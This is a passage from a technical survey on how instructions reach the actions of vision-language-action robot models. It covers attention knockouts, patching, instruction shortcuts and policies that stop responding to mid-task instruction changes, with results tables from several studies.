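This study comes closest to a word-by-word comparison, but it still erases words in groups. None of these studies measures both the attention on each word and the effect of changing that word alone, at every step of the same agent's route. The nearest work on newer models examines image tokens instead of words. *NavBind* (2026) gives navigation VLAs an instruction with two different endings at a fork in the route and compares attention with gradients over those tokens. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) masks the image tokens that its method ranks highest and measures how far the robot's movement shifts.

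Testing a navigation agent word by word would not take much compute. With Chen and colleagues' procedure, one forced run without a word is enough to measure that word's effect at every step. The 2,349 R2R instructions for unfamiliar buildings have about 30 words each, so testing the whole set would take some 70,000 runs of about six steps. For each step, the experimenter could compute the rank correlation between the attention weights and the changes in the agent's action probabilities, as Abnar and Zuidema did for their grammar model.

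Such a test would still miss redundant words. In "turn left and take the door on your left", erasing either "left" may change nothing, while erasing both sends the agent the wrong way. The agent may also shift its attention when a word changes. In the example maps of *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (2021), an agent trained on altered instructions attended to the words around a replaced one and still found its way. An experimenter who erased only single words would conclude that the replaced word had never mattered, so the test should also erase pairs and phrases.

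## By which routes does an instruction reach the actions of a robot model?

Changing a word in the instruction shows its total effect on the action, but not the route by which it has that effect. In some robot models, a word can influence the arm's movement even if the action tokens never attend to it, because other tokens have already taken in its content. To trace the route, researchers block attention between chosen groups of tokens and run the robot again.

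### Direct and indirect routes

In π0.5, the words and image patches form a block of tokens called the prefix, within which they can attend to each other. According to *π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, the action expert attends to the prefix, but nothing in the prefix attends to the action expert.

The word "milk" can therefore reach the robot's movements in two ways. On the direct route, action tokens attend to the word. On the indirect route, image tokens attend to the word, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens.

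A map of attention from action tokens to words shows only the direct route. Suppose an action token gives 0.05 of its attention to "milk" and 0.30 to the image patches that show the carton, and a fifth of the information in those patches came from "milk". If information mixes in proportion to the attention weights, the word contributes 0.05 directly and 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 through the patches. The map shows the 0.05 but misses the 0.06, which is counted as attention to the image.

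In OpenVLA, the instruction can reach the actions only through text tokens, because the image patches come before the text and can't attend to it. These tokens need not be the instruction's own words, since tokens at the end of the prompt can attend to everything before them.

### Blocking a route

In an attention knockout, the experimenter adds a mask $M$ to the match scores before the softmax:

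$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 where token $i$ may attend to token $j$, and a large negative number where it may not, which makes the attention weight zero. The model's parameters and inputs stay the same.

A knockout removes one input and strengthens the others, because the remaining weights still add up to 1. In the example of the agent beside a sofa, blocking "sofa" raises the weight of "left" from 0.08 to 0.20, and the total push to the left rises from 0.32 to 0.79.

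In *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues blocked attention at two stages. While π0.5 encoded its inputs, they stopped words and image patches from attending to each other, which blocks the indirect route. While it generated actions, they stopped the action tokens from attending either to the text, which blocks the direct route, or to the images. In OpenVLA, the block at the encoding stage stopped the prompt from attending to the image. Each block applied to all layers. The table gives the success rate over 200 episodes per suite, and LIBERO-10 is the suite of ten long tasks.

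| Model and blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between words and images | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, both of these | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| π0.5, actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
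| OpenVLA, actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, prompt to images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, actions to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Without direct access to the text, π0.5 did as well as before on three of the four suites, while OpenVLA failed every episode on all four.

LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite for π0.5. With both routes closed, the model succeeded in 10.5% of episodes, about what it would get by carrying out the same one of the ten tasks every time. Opening only the direct route raised this to 11.5%, and opening only the indirect route raised it to 96.5%. So on this suite the indirect route carries practically the whole instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% and 46.0% of episodes with both routes closed, probably because it can infer much of the task from the scene. Its high scores on those suites with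 only the direct route closed are therefore weaker evidence that the instruction arrived by the indirect route.

OpenVLA's zero scores with the text blocked are harder to interpret, because its text tokens also carry information about the image. When the action tokens couldn't attend to the image patches, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Spatial. Visual information must have reached the action tokens through the prompt tokens, which had attended to the patches earlier. Blocking the text therefore removes some visual information along with the instruction, so the zeros don't show how much OpenVLA depends on the words themselves.

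### Instruction words and structural tokens

The text in π0.5's prefix contains a start token and a newline as well as the instruction. When Shi and colleagues blocked the action tokens from attending to the instruction words, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to 86.0%. When they instead blocked attention to the start token and the newline, it fell to 57.5%. Most of the loss from blocking all text on this suite may thus have little to do with direct attention to the instruction words. Averaged over the four suites, blocking only the instruction words lowered success by 1.3 percentage points.

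The start token is the attention sink that Zheng and colleagues studied. In Shi and colleagues' attention summary, groups of queries sent roughly 28–45% of their attention to it. Blocking it forces that attention onto other tokens, which could disturb the movements even if the start token contains nothing about the task. But in π0.5 the start token and the newline can also attend to the instruction, so blocking them may remove information about the task. The knockout can't distinguish this loss of information from the effect of redirected attention.

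The test on OpenVLA separated only the newline from the rest of the prompt. Blocking the newline lowered success by 0.4 points on average, and blocking the rest reduced it to zero. The rest includes the instruction, the fixed question around it ("What action should the robot take to"), and the closing "Out:". OpenVLA may therefore depend on the instruction words, on the template tokens that have attended to them, or on both.

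### Why blocking more can do less harm

A drop in success after a knockout doesn't prove that the task requires the blocked information. In the table, π0.5 never succeeded on LIBERO-10 when words and images couldn't exchange information, but it succeeded in 71.5% of episodes when Shi and colleagues also stopped the actions from attending to the text. If the first knockout had done harm only by removing information the task requires, removing more could not have helped.

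A likely explanation is that the first cut left the action tokens attending to word vectors computed without attention to any image, which π0.5 had not encountered in training. These vectors may have disrupted the action expert until the second cut blocked access to them. If so, the 0.0% reflects the damage from unfamiliar inputs rather than the importance of the indirect route.

Shi and colleagues say that knockout tests whether a route is necessary under one particular intervention. Even a large drop in performance doesn't show that the blocked route could control the action on its own. To show that, an experimenter has to put different information on the route and check whether the action changes to match, as in activation patching.

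### What the tokens carry

Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used patching to find out what the image and text tokens contain at each depth. They worked with π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, in scenes with two objects, such as an apple and a banana, one on the left and one on the right. They copied vectors from a donor run into another run and measured how far the planned movement shifted towards the other object:

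$$E = \frac{u \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ is the change in the arm's path after patching, and $r$ is the change when the instruction names the other object instead. If naming the other object moves the end of the path 20 cm to the right, and patching moves it 15 cm to the right and 5 cm forward, then $E$ is (15 × 20 + 5 × 0) / 20² = 0.75, based on these endpoints alone. A value of 0 means no shift towards the other object, and 1 means a complete shift.

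One comparison used two runs with the same image but different instructions. In π0.5, copying the image tokens' middle-layer vectors from one run into the other redirected the arm. These vectors could differ only because the image tokens had attended to the instruction, so this is direct evidence that the instruction reaches the actions indirectly, through the image tokens. The same copying had no effect in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot because their image tokens, like OpenVLA's, can't attend to the instruction that follows them.

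In another comparison, the instruction stayed the same and the two objects changed places. Copying text tokens from the deeper layers now redirected the arm, so these tokens must have contained the target's location. In MolmoAct2, copying just four text tokens at layer 18 produced 89% of the effect of copying all of them.

A dark column in a deep layer's map may therefore mean that the action expert is getting the object's location from a token that happens to be at a word's position. A noun's column may also be pale even though the noun affected the action. Copying the noun's vector changed which object the arm went for, but mainly in the early layers, and the effect weakened with depth, so the noun may already have had its effect by the time the action expert attends to the text.

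The expert also draws on few layers. In π0.5, replacing everything the expert received from three neighbouring layers shifted the path by over 70% at the best position. When Swann and colleagues let the expert access only layers 14–16 of 18, a real robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 when it could access all layers. A map averaged over all 18 layers would consist mostly of weights the policy does not need.

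All the patching used 13 pairs of objects in two possible positions and took place at the first time step, so it can't show which tokens matter once the arm is about to grasp something.

### An instruction that recalls a place

The studies above compare routes in scenes where the target is in its usual place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the target in five tasks from LIBERO-Object. They used a perturbation from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark that swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction the same. They counted a reach if the gripper's first closure was on the requested object.

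Five of the six VLAs tested never reached the moved object. In 796 of 800 episodes, they went to where it had stood in the training demonstrations. The sixth, π0.5, went there in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

A robot arm that returns to a place it learned in training may be following the scene or the instruction. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, choosing cases where that object was not where it had been in training. OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), SmolVLA and TurboVLA nearly always went to the place required by the scene's original task. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut.

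π0.5, its predecessor π0 and a variant called π0-FAST mostly went to the training place of the newly requested object, even though something else stood there. π0.5 did so in 157 of 200 episodes and reached the requested object in only 2. For these models, the instruction does influence the arm, but it works like a remembered address. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

The distinction may change how to interpret the earlier experiments in which robots went for the old item after the instruction named a new one. In the LIBERO-Object training data, the target objects of all ten tasks share only two positions. An arm that moves to the milk's usual position can therefore end up at the ketchup, which makes it look as if the word "milk" had no effect.

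### Correct attention, wrong place

π0.5's failures are not simply failures to find the object. Zhang and colleagues measured word-to-image attention from the requested object's name to the patches showing it after the move. Averaged over nine objects, these patches received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch, and 1.3 times as much when the instruction named another object. In the four other models they measured this way, attention to the named object stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

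A word-to-image map of π0.5 would thus show the name connected to the right object in episodes where the arm goes to the wrong place. To test whether this connection had any influence, Zhang and colleagues cut the two routes separately. They cut the indirect route by stopping image tokens from attending to the instruction. Words could still attend to the image, so this cut is narrower than the one in *VLA-Trace*. They cut the direct route by stopping action tokens from attending to the instruction.

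They also checked that each cut closed the intended route. With the direct route closed, changing the keys and values of the instruction tokens did not affect the actions. With the indirect route closed, reordering the words did not affect the image tokens. The table shows the results for π0.5 in 200 episodes with moved objects.

| Route closed | Reached the moved object | Went to its training place | Completed the task |
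|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Indirect | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter rule here. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where the targets of other tasks had stood in training, so they left those cases out because the arm could have closed on the object by repeating a movement learned in training. This exclusion is also why more episodes ended in success than in a counted reach when the direct route was closed.

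Cutting the indirect route eliminated all 29 reaches, so π0.5 was already using the object's position in the image when it succeeded. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the reaches and reduced trips to the training place by almost half. The instruction was helping the arm find the object through the indirect route but drawing it back to the training place through the direct one. A repeat with 250 episodes gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches with both routes intact, none without the indirect route and 71 without the direct one.

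Zhang and colleagues then tested what information the direct route carries by letting the action tokens attend to a different instruction from the image tokens. In the orange juice task, they gave the image tokens no instruction and the action tokens an instruction for a second object. The gripper closed where that object had been in training in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the action tokens had no instruction either. This is stronger evidence than cutting a route alone, because it shows that the direct route can steer the arm to a particular place.

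In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route closed. The remembered place and the visible object coincide in these scenes, so either route leads to the same spot. In the repeat, π0.5 reached the object 249 times out of 250 with the direct route closed and 213 times with the indirect route closed. An experimenter who closed each route only in familiar scenes might conclude that neither matters much, because a knockout can't distinguish a route that carries nothing from one whose content is also available elsewhere.

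### The same map in different models

For π0.5, an action-to-word map shows a route that is almost unnecessary in familiar scenes and often harmful when an object has moved. Dark cells, which mark strong attention, don't show which situation the robot is in. A darker map also wouldn't mean that the robot follows instructions better, since stronger attention to the instruction could just as well make it more likely to move towards the object's old place.

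The individual columns are unreliable as well. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens from attending to the requested object's name, but not to the other words, π0.5 reached the moved object 30 times, compared with 29 times without blocking. On this direct route, only blocking the whole instruction made a large difference. The other words had presumably taken up the name's content during encoding, so the shortcut did not depend on "soup" through the column labelled "soup". But on the indirect route, blocking the name alone eliminated every reach.

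Heatmaps of attention from actions to the image have a similar weakness. Closing the direct route more than doubled how often the arm reached the moved object, but the action tokens' attention to that object barely changed, at 1.04 times its previous value in the median episode.

If OpenVLA's action-to-word attention map includes the whole prompt, it covers the only connection through which an instruction can reach the actions. But the model's text tokens also carry information about the scene, so a large share of attention to text doesn't mean that the model relies heavily on language. Comparing this share with π0.5's would be little help in judging which model follows instructions better.

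Models with the same kinds of connections can use them differently. In π0, closing the direct route had almost no effect. The arm went to the training place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. Closing the indirect route sent it to the other training place in 72 episodes. The image tokens in this model evidently help to select a remembered place, so we can't assume that the indirect route always guides the arm to the visible object.

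The routes aren't fully separate, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The words on π0.5's direct route have attended to the image, and the image tokens may carry remembered places as well as visible ones. Within the action expert, *π0* (2024) specifies that all action tokens attend to each other, so a cut has to block the instruction from every action token. Otherwise, the instruction could enter through one token and spread to the rest.

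### Amplifying one route and suppressing the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a method for correcting the robot's movements without retraining, which they call Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). For each chunk, π0.5 predicts ten times how to change the noise. They call this predicted change the velocity, $v$. At each step, PSG computes $v$ normally and once with each route restricted:

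$$v_g = v - v[\text{image} \nrightarrow \text{names}], \qquad v_d = v - v[\text{actions} \nrightarrow \text{instruction}]$$

The crossed arrow means that the tokens on the left can't attend to those on the right. The difference $v_g$ is therefore the contribution of the indirect route, here limited to the main camera and the names of objects and places, and $v_d$ is the contribution of the direct route. PSG then uses

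$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d, \qquad a = 5,\; b = 1.$$

In an invented one-dimensional example, negative velocities point left to the training place and positive velocities point right to the moved object. The normal prediction is −0.2. If image tokens couldn't attend to the names, the prediction would be −0.3, so $v_g$ is −0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.1. If action tokens couldn't attend to the instruction, the prediction would be 0.1, so $v_d$ is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The corrected velocity is −0.2 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the arm moves right.

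The method needs no object coordinates and does not change how the gripper opens and closes. It takes about 0.25 seconds per chunk instead of roughly 0.16. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CAG, a method that strengthens the effect of the instruction as a whole, and with RSS, a version of π0.5 that its developers trained further. The figures for moved objects are averages over three LIBERO-PRO suites.

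| Policy | Reached moved objects | Completed tasks with moved objects | Completed original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.6% | 31.7% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 61.1% | 29.6% | 87.7% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 76.5% | 44.7% | 95.2% |
| RSS | 78.7% | 46.1% | 96.6% |

On LIBERO-Object, where the shortcut is strongest, π0.5 reached the moved object in 52.6% of episodes with PSG and 22.0% without it. It completed 40.8% of the tasks with PSG and 16.6% without it. When the moved object was the milk, π0.5 reached it in 46 of 50 episodes with PSG and in none without it.

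The routes need separate treatment because amplifying both at once, as CAG does, can reinforce the wrong one. With CAG, the robot reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21, and most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which stood in the soup's old place.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights $a$ and $b$ on tasks that overlap with the evaluation, but the gains don't depend on that overlap. Reaches on LIBERO-Object also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in the episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose the weights. In a separate test of 200 episodes, π0.5 reached the moved object 42 times. Amplifying only the indirect route raised this to 89, suppressing only the direct route to 75, and doing both to 105.

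PSG fails where the model hasn't connected the name to the object. The patches for BBQ sauce, for example, received less attention under its own name than under another object's name, and PSG added no reaches in the 50 episodes of that task. Jiang and colleagues' heatmap shows a similar error, with the words for BBQ sauce attending to the tomato sauce. Distance also limits PSG. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects from LIBERO-Object more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached none of them in 246 episodes without PSG and only 17 with it.

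## Can attention stay on an instruction that has stopped having an effect?

Tests usually give a robot one instruction for the whole episode. In practice, a user may change the instruction while the arm is moving, for example by asking for the salad dressing when the robot is already reaching for the soup. Such a change is a useful test of attention maps because the new words may affect the robot's actions much less than they would have at the start.

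### Two identical bowls

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested π0.5 and π0 on two LIBERO tasks that share a scene. The scene has two identical black bowls, one on the stove and one on a wooden cabinet. The robot is instructed to put the stove bowl on a plate in one task and the cabinet bowl on the plate in the other. At the start, the robot can only know which bowl to fetch from the instruction.

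At a chosen step, Li and colleagues replaced one instruction with the other. They counted a run as a success if the robot completed the new task before the old one. Runs from the same starting state used the same random noise, so they were identical up to the switch. The table shows the successes in 20 trials.

| Model and switch | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, stove to cabinet | 20 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
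| π0.5, cabinet to stove | 20 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| π0, stove to cabinet | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| π0, cabinet to stove | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0 |

π0.5 followed none of the 520 instruction switches made at step 20 or later. The gripper normally closes on the bowl after 37 to 51 steps, so both models stopped following new instructions long before they touched anything. In 160 trials with switches at steps 12 to 42, π0.5 completed the old task in 71.9% and neither task in 26.9%.

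### The transmission ratio

To measure how much a new instruction changes the planned movement at a given moment, Li and colleagues define the transmission ratio. It is the fraction of the needed redirection that the policy's action expresses:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta \cdot d^{*}}{\lVert d^{*} \rVert^{2}}$$

The needed redirection $d^{*}$ is the average movement in successful runs of the new task that start from similar states, minus the average movement the policy plans under the old instruction. The policy's response $\Delta$ is the average movement it plans under the new instruction minus the average it plans under the old one, given the same images and arm position.

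Suppose the arm would move 4 cm to the left under the old instruction, while successful runs of the new task move 6 cm to the right from the same position. With rightward movement as the first coordinate and forward movement as the second, $d^{*}$ is (10, 0). Under the new instruction, the policy plans to move 3 cm to the left and 2 cm forward, so $\Delta$ is (1, 2). The ratio is (1 × 10 + 2 × 0) / 10² = 0.1. The forward movement doesn't raise the ratio because it brings the arm no closer to the new path.

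Swann and colleagues' patching score has the same form, but it compares a movement with the policy's response to another object's name. That comparison would not work here because the policy's response may disappear.

Li and colleagues computed the ratio at points along 77 runs of π0 and 80 of π0.5 in which the robot carried out the old instruction undisturbed. At each point, they also checked what the policy would do under the other instruction.

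| Step | Ratio in π0 | Ratio in π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Over the same period, attention from the action tokens to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its starting value in both models. At step 20, the new instruction no longer moved π0.5's plan towards the new bowl, even though the action tokens attended to the words about as much as at the start.

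The ratio doesn't predict success by itself either. In π0 it stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 through the approach and the grasp, so the words still had a clear effect on the plan, but the model followed none of its 160 switches at steps 12 to 42. A partial redirection probably leaves the arm so close to the old bowl that the next images steer the plan back toward it. In π0.5 the ratio recovered to 0.13 at step 30 and 0.45 at step 60, but no switches succeeded there either.

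### A map with the right word on top

Li and colleagues examined one run of π0.5 in more detail. At step 30, when the arm was on its way to the bowl on the stove, they queried the policy with the instruction for the cabinet bowl. The most attended word was "cabinet", which still received 89% of the attention it had received at the start of the run. (They left out the start token, an attention sink that takes about 0.3 of the attention at every step.) But all 16 movements they sampled went to the bowl on the stove. The same instruction had sent the arm towards the cabinet at the start of the run.

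The robot does not fetch the cabinet bowl, even though this map is darkest on the one word that distinguishes the two tasks. Anyone reading the map by eye would think it ideal and expect the robot to fetch that bowl.

Switching the instruction redistributed 16% of the attention on the main camera image at the start, 7% at step 20 and only 6% at step 30, but the figure rose again to 13% at step 40.

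*DeRail* (2026), a study of instruction changes in five robot policies, found a similar decline in OpenVLA-OFT with more comparisons. It measured how far attention over the image patches moved when only the instruction changed:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of patch $j$ under the two instructions. After 24 steps of the old task, this distance had fallen from its starting value of 0.156 to 0.084 for the main camera, and from 0.162 to 0.074 for the wrist camera. It fell in all 12 ordered pairs of tasks, though the study used only one starting configuration and one run per task.

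So how much image attention shifts when a word is changed may be a better warning sign than how much attention the word gets. But measuring that shift requires a second query with a different instruction, and anyone who runs it can compare the planned movements directly.

Two gaps remain in the evidence on word attention. Li and colleagues measured attention weights rather than value-weighted contributions, so the words may have contributed less even though their weights stayed the same. Their image maps also average over all layers and heads. If they averaged word attention the same way, the average could hide a drop in the few layers that the action expert mostly draws on.

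### Where the instructions stop making a difference

*DeRail* also traced the instruction through π0.5 at two moments of a run towards a wine bottle. At step 10 the gripper was still approaching, and at step 25 it was close to the bottle. At each moment the experimenters tried four instructions, keeping the images, the arm position and the noise the same. For each component they took the four resulting vectors $h_1, \dots, h_4$ and computed how different they were:

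$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(h_i - h_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{RMS}(h_i)^2 + \mathrm{RMS}(h_j)^2\right)}}$$

RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical size of a vector's entries. $D$ is 0 if the instruction does not change the vectors.

| Vectors | Step 10 | Step 25 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the object, in the backbone | 0.782 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Final newline token, in the backbone | 0.551 | 0.497 | 90% |
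| Action expert, first denoising step | 0.250 | 0.039 | 16% |
| Action expert, last denoising step | 0.737 | 0.141 | 19% |

The high value in the first row is unsurprising because the object words differ between the instructions. The newline is more informative because it is the same token in all four prompts, so any difference in it must come from the other tokens. Near the bottle, the newline still differed between instructions, whereas the action expert hardly did.

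*DeRail* concludes that the distinction weakens during action generation, and a second run showed the same pattern. However, the trace follows text tokens, not image tokens. In Shi and colleagues' knockouts, the image tokens carried nearly the whole instruction to π0.5's actions on LIBERO-Goal, the suite that includes the wine bottle. The distinction may therefore have weakened in the image tokens before it reached the action expert.

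### Adding attention to the new words

If the robot ignored a new instruction because it attended too little to it, more attention should help. Li and colleagues tested this on π0.5 by adding a constant $\beta$ to the match scores between the action tokens and the new instruction's tokens. This multiplies each weight by $e^{\beta}$ before the softmax divides by the total. The factor is about 7 for $\beta = 2$ and 148 for $\beta = 5$, so an instruction with 10% of the attention would get 45% with $\beta = 2$ and 94% with $\beta = 5$.

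The table shows the outcomes of 80 switches per method, again at steps 12 to 42.

| Method | New task | Old task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the instruction only | 1.2% | 66.2% | 32.5% |
| Also discard movements already planned | 3.8% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| Add attention, β = 2 | 3.8% | 68.8% | 27.5% |
| Add attention, β = 5 | 5.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Amplify the difference between instructions | 11.2% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
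| Return the arm to its starting pose | 88.8% | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Extra attention, added as either a smaller or a larger constant, raised success from one trial in 80 to three or four. Discarding the movements planned before the switch, without any extra attention, did as well as the smaller constant. With the larger constant, the robot completed the old task less often, so the extra attention did affect the arm, but the robot mostly stalled instead of fetching the new bowl.

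In the last row, a scripted controller opened the gripper and moved the arm back to its initial pose. The unchanged policy then usually followed the new instruction, which shows that it could still use the new words. Whether it followed the instruction depended far more on the arm's position and what the cameras showed from there than on the attention on the words.

Amplifying the difference between instructions means planning with both and exaggerating the contrast:

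$$\tilde v = v_{\text{new}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v$ is again the predicted change to the noise, and $w$ sets the strength. The method worked in 8 or 9 of 20 trials at step 12, but in at most 1 of 20 at each later step. One would expect this if the two plans had become nearly the same, because there would be little difference left to exaggerate.

A related method did much better in other scenes. *DeRail* subtracts the plans for tasks whose demonstrations pass close to the gripper's current position. On a custom set of instruction switches in the CALVIN simulator, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches at steps 15 to 21, and from 0.8% to 14.2% for switches at steps 21 to 27. In those scenes the words evidently still affected the plan, but too weakly to redirect the robot without help. How much of its effect an instruction loses therefore depends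 on the scene and the moment, and success rates alone can overstate the loss.

### Why training allows a policy to ignore the words

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations, each of which has a single instruction from beginning to end. Early on, the arm passes through positions common to several tasks, so the policy needs the words to distinguish them. Once the arm is moving towards the stove bowl, the images and the arm's motion show which task is under way, and the words add no further information.

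Their proof makes this precise. Let $\chi$ stand for everything the policy knows apart from the instruction, such as the images, the arm's position and its recent motion. The committed region $C$ contains every $\chi$ for which the training data leave only one possible instruction, written $g(\chi)$. Now take any policy $\pi$ and construct a second policy $\tilde\pi$ that is the same outside $C$. Inside $C$, it ignores the instruction it receives and acts as $\pi$ would under $g(\chi)$. The difference between their training losses is

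$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[\chi \in C]\,\big(\ell(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi, g(\chi)), A) - \ell(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi, L), A)\big)\Big] = 0,$$

where $L$ is the instruction in a training example, $A$ is the demonstrated movement and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. Inside $C$, $L$ always equals $g(\chi)$, so the two terms cancel in every example. Training can't tell the two policies apart, although $\tilde\pi$ has a transmission ratio of zero throughout $C$ wherever a redirection is needed.

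Suppose 50 demonstrations pass just above the bowl on the stove, all with the instruction to fetch that bowl. None of them shows what the arm should do at that point when the instruction names the cabinet instead, and 5,000 more like them wouldn't either.

The proof shows that a policy can ignore the words without penalty, but not that training will produce such a policy. For that step, Li and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that neural networks tend to use the simplest cue that works. The ratio of about 0.4 in π0 shows that a trained policy can retain part of its response to the words. The proof also assumes that the committed region has a sharp boundary, whereas in real data the task becomes clear gradually.

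The argument doesn't imply that attention must fall. The loss depends only on the predicted movements, so inside the committed region a policy can keep attending to the words without increasing the loss, as long as they don't change what it does.

### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, a new instruction should lose its effect when the task becomes recognizable without an instruction. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the task from image features computed with an empty instruction. At the start, the probe could not tell the two bowl tasks apart. By step 10, it was right 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5. By the same step, success after a switch of instruction had fallen to half or less.

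The explanation also predicts that different words should lose their effect at different times. The arm's direction reveals which object it will pick up long before it reveals where the object will go. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20 and 1 of 48 at step 60. When the new instruction kept the same bowl and changed only its destination, π0.5 followed all 48 switches up to step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. These switches stopped working only at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old destination. So in "put the bowl on the stove", "bowl" may have stopped mattering while "stove" still determines what will happen, and the total attention on the instruction can't show this difference.

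Finally, demonstrations that include switches should restore the effect of the words. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 further on simulated episodes in which a scripted controller carried the arm towards the new bowl after a switch. The model then followed 87.5% of switches at steps 12 to 42, compared with 1.2% before. (They also trained versions with a special grounding token.)

A few contrasting examples may not be enough, though. *DeRail* added 100 short demonstrations of the instruction "remain still" to the training of OpenVLA-OFT, starting from positions across the workspace. It then gave this instruction to a robot in the middle of a task. The robot's gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average over the next 20 steps and 41.3 cm over the next 100. In all 50 runs, the gripper ended at least 10 cm from where it had been when the instruction changed.

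### Beyond two related models

Li and colleagues worked only in simulation, with two models from the same family, so their result on word attention may not hold for other designs. The failure to follow a new instruction is more widespread. In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) gave GR00T N1.7 a new instruction in 2,160 simulated episodes. The robot completed the new task in 96 of them, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. Timing mattered here too. When the new instruction came after 10% of the time the old task usually takes, the robot completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes. When it came after 25%, the robot did so in 15.

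Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, reached a similar explanation independently. They switched instructions at many points of the LIBERO-Goal tasks and found average success rates of 25% for OpenVLA-OFT, 30% for MolmoAct and 40% for π0.5, although each model exceeded 90% without a switch. On a real arm, they report that π0.5 followed 7% of switches before further training, 33% after training on ordinary demonstrations and 73% after training that included transitions between tasks. (The individual cases in their table average 24%, 40% and 84%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order is the same.)

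Chen and colleagues also propose a measure of instruction use that requires neither attention weights nor a full run of the robot. At a state $s$, they compute the conditional mutual information between the action $A$ and the instruction $L$:

$$I_s(A; L) = H_s(A) - H_s(A \mid L)$$

$H_s$ is the entropy at that state, a measure of how varied the actions are. The first term is computed from the actions sampled under all instructions pooled together, and the second from the actions under each instruction separately. If the policy acts the same way under every instruction, the terms are equal and the difference is zero. Across several models and training variants, this measure correlated at 0.74 with success after a switch. Unlike the transmission ratio, it counts any difference in movement, including one in the wrong direction.

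Neither *Heed* nor *ReSteer* reports attention to the instruction words, so whether it also persists in GR00T N1.7 or MolmoAct is an open question.

### Corrections about how to move

The switches above change which task the robot should do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* examined words that describe how to do a task already under way, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it. It tested five VLAs on simulated pick-and-place tasks, including two designed to follow instructions more closely, InstructVLA and LangForce.

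For each failed episode, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections identified the cause of the failure. The experimenters then reran each episode from the same starting state with the correction added to the task instruction. They also reran it with a reversed correction, which had "left" for "right" and "after" for "before", and with no correction, only new random noise.

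The table shows how many failures each rerun turned into successes. It also shows the ratio of per-token attention on the correction to per-token attention on the task instruction.

| Model | Attention ratio | New noise only | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.91 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 0.70 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 0.72 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
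| InstructVLA | 0.41 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 1.03 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

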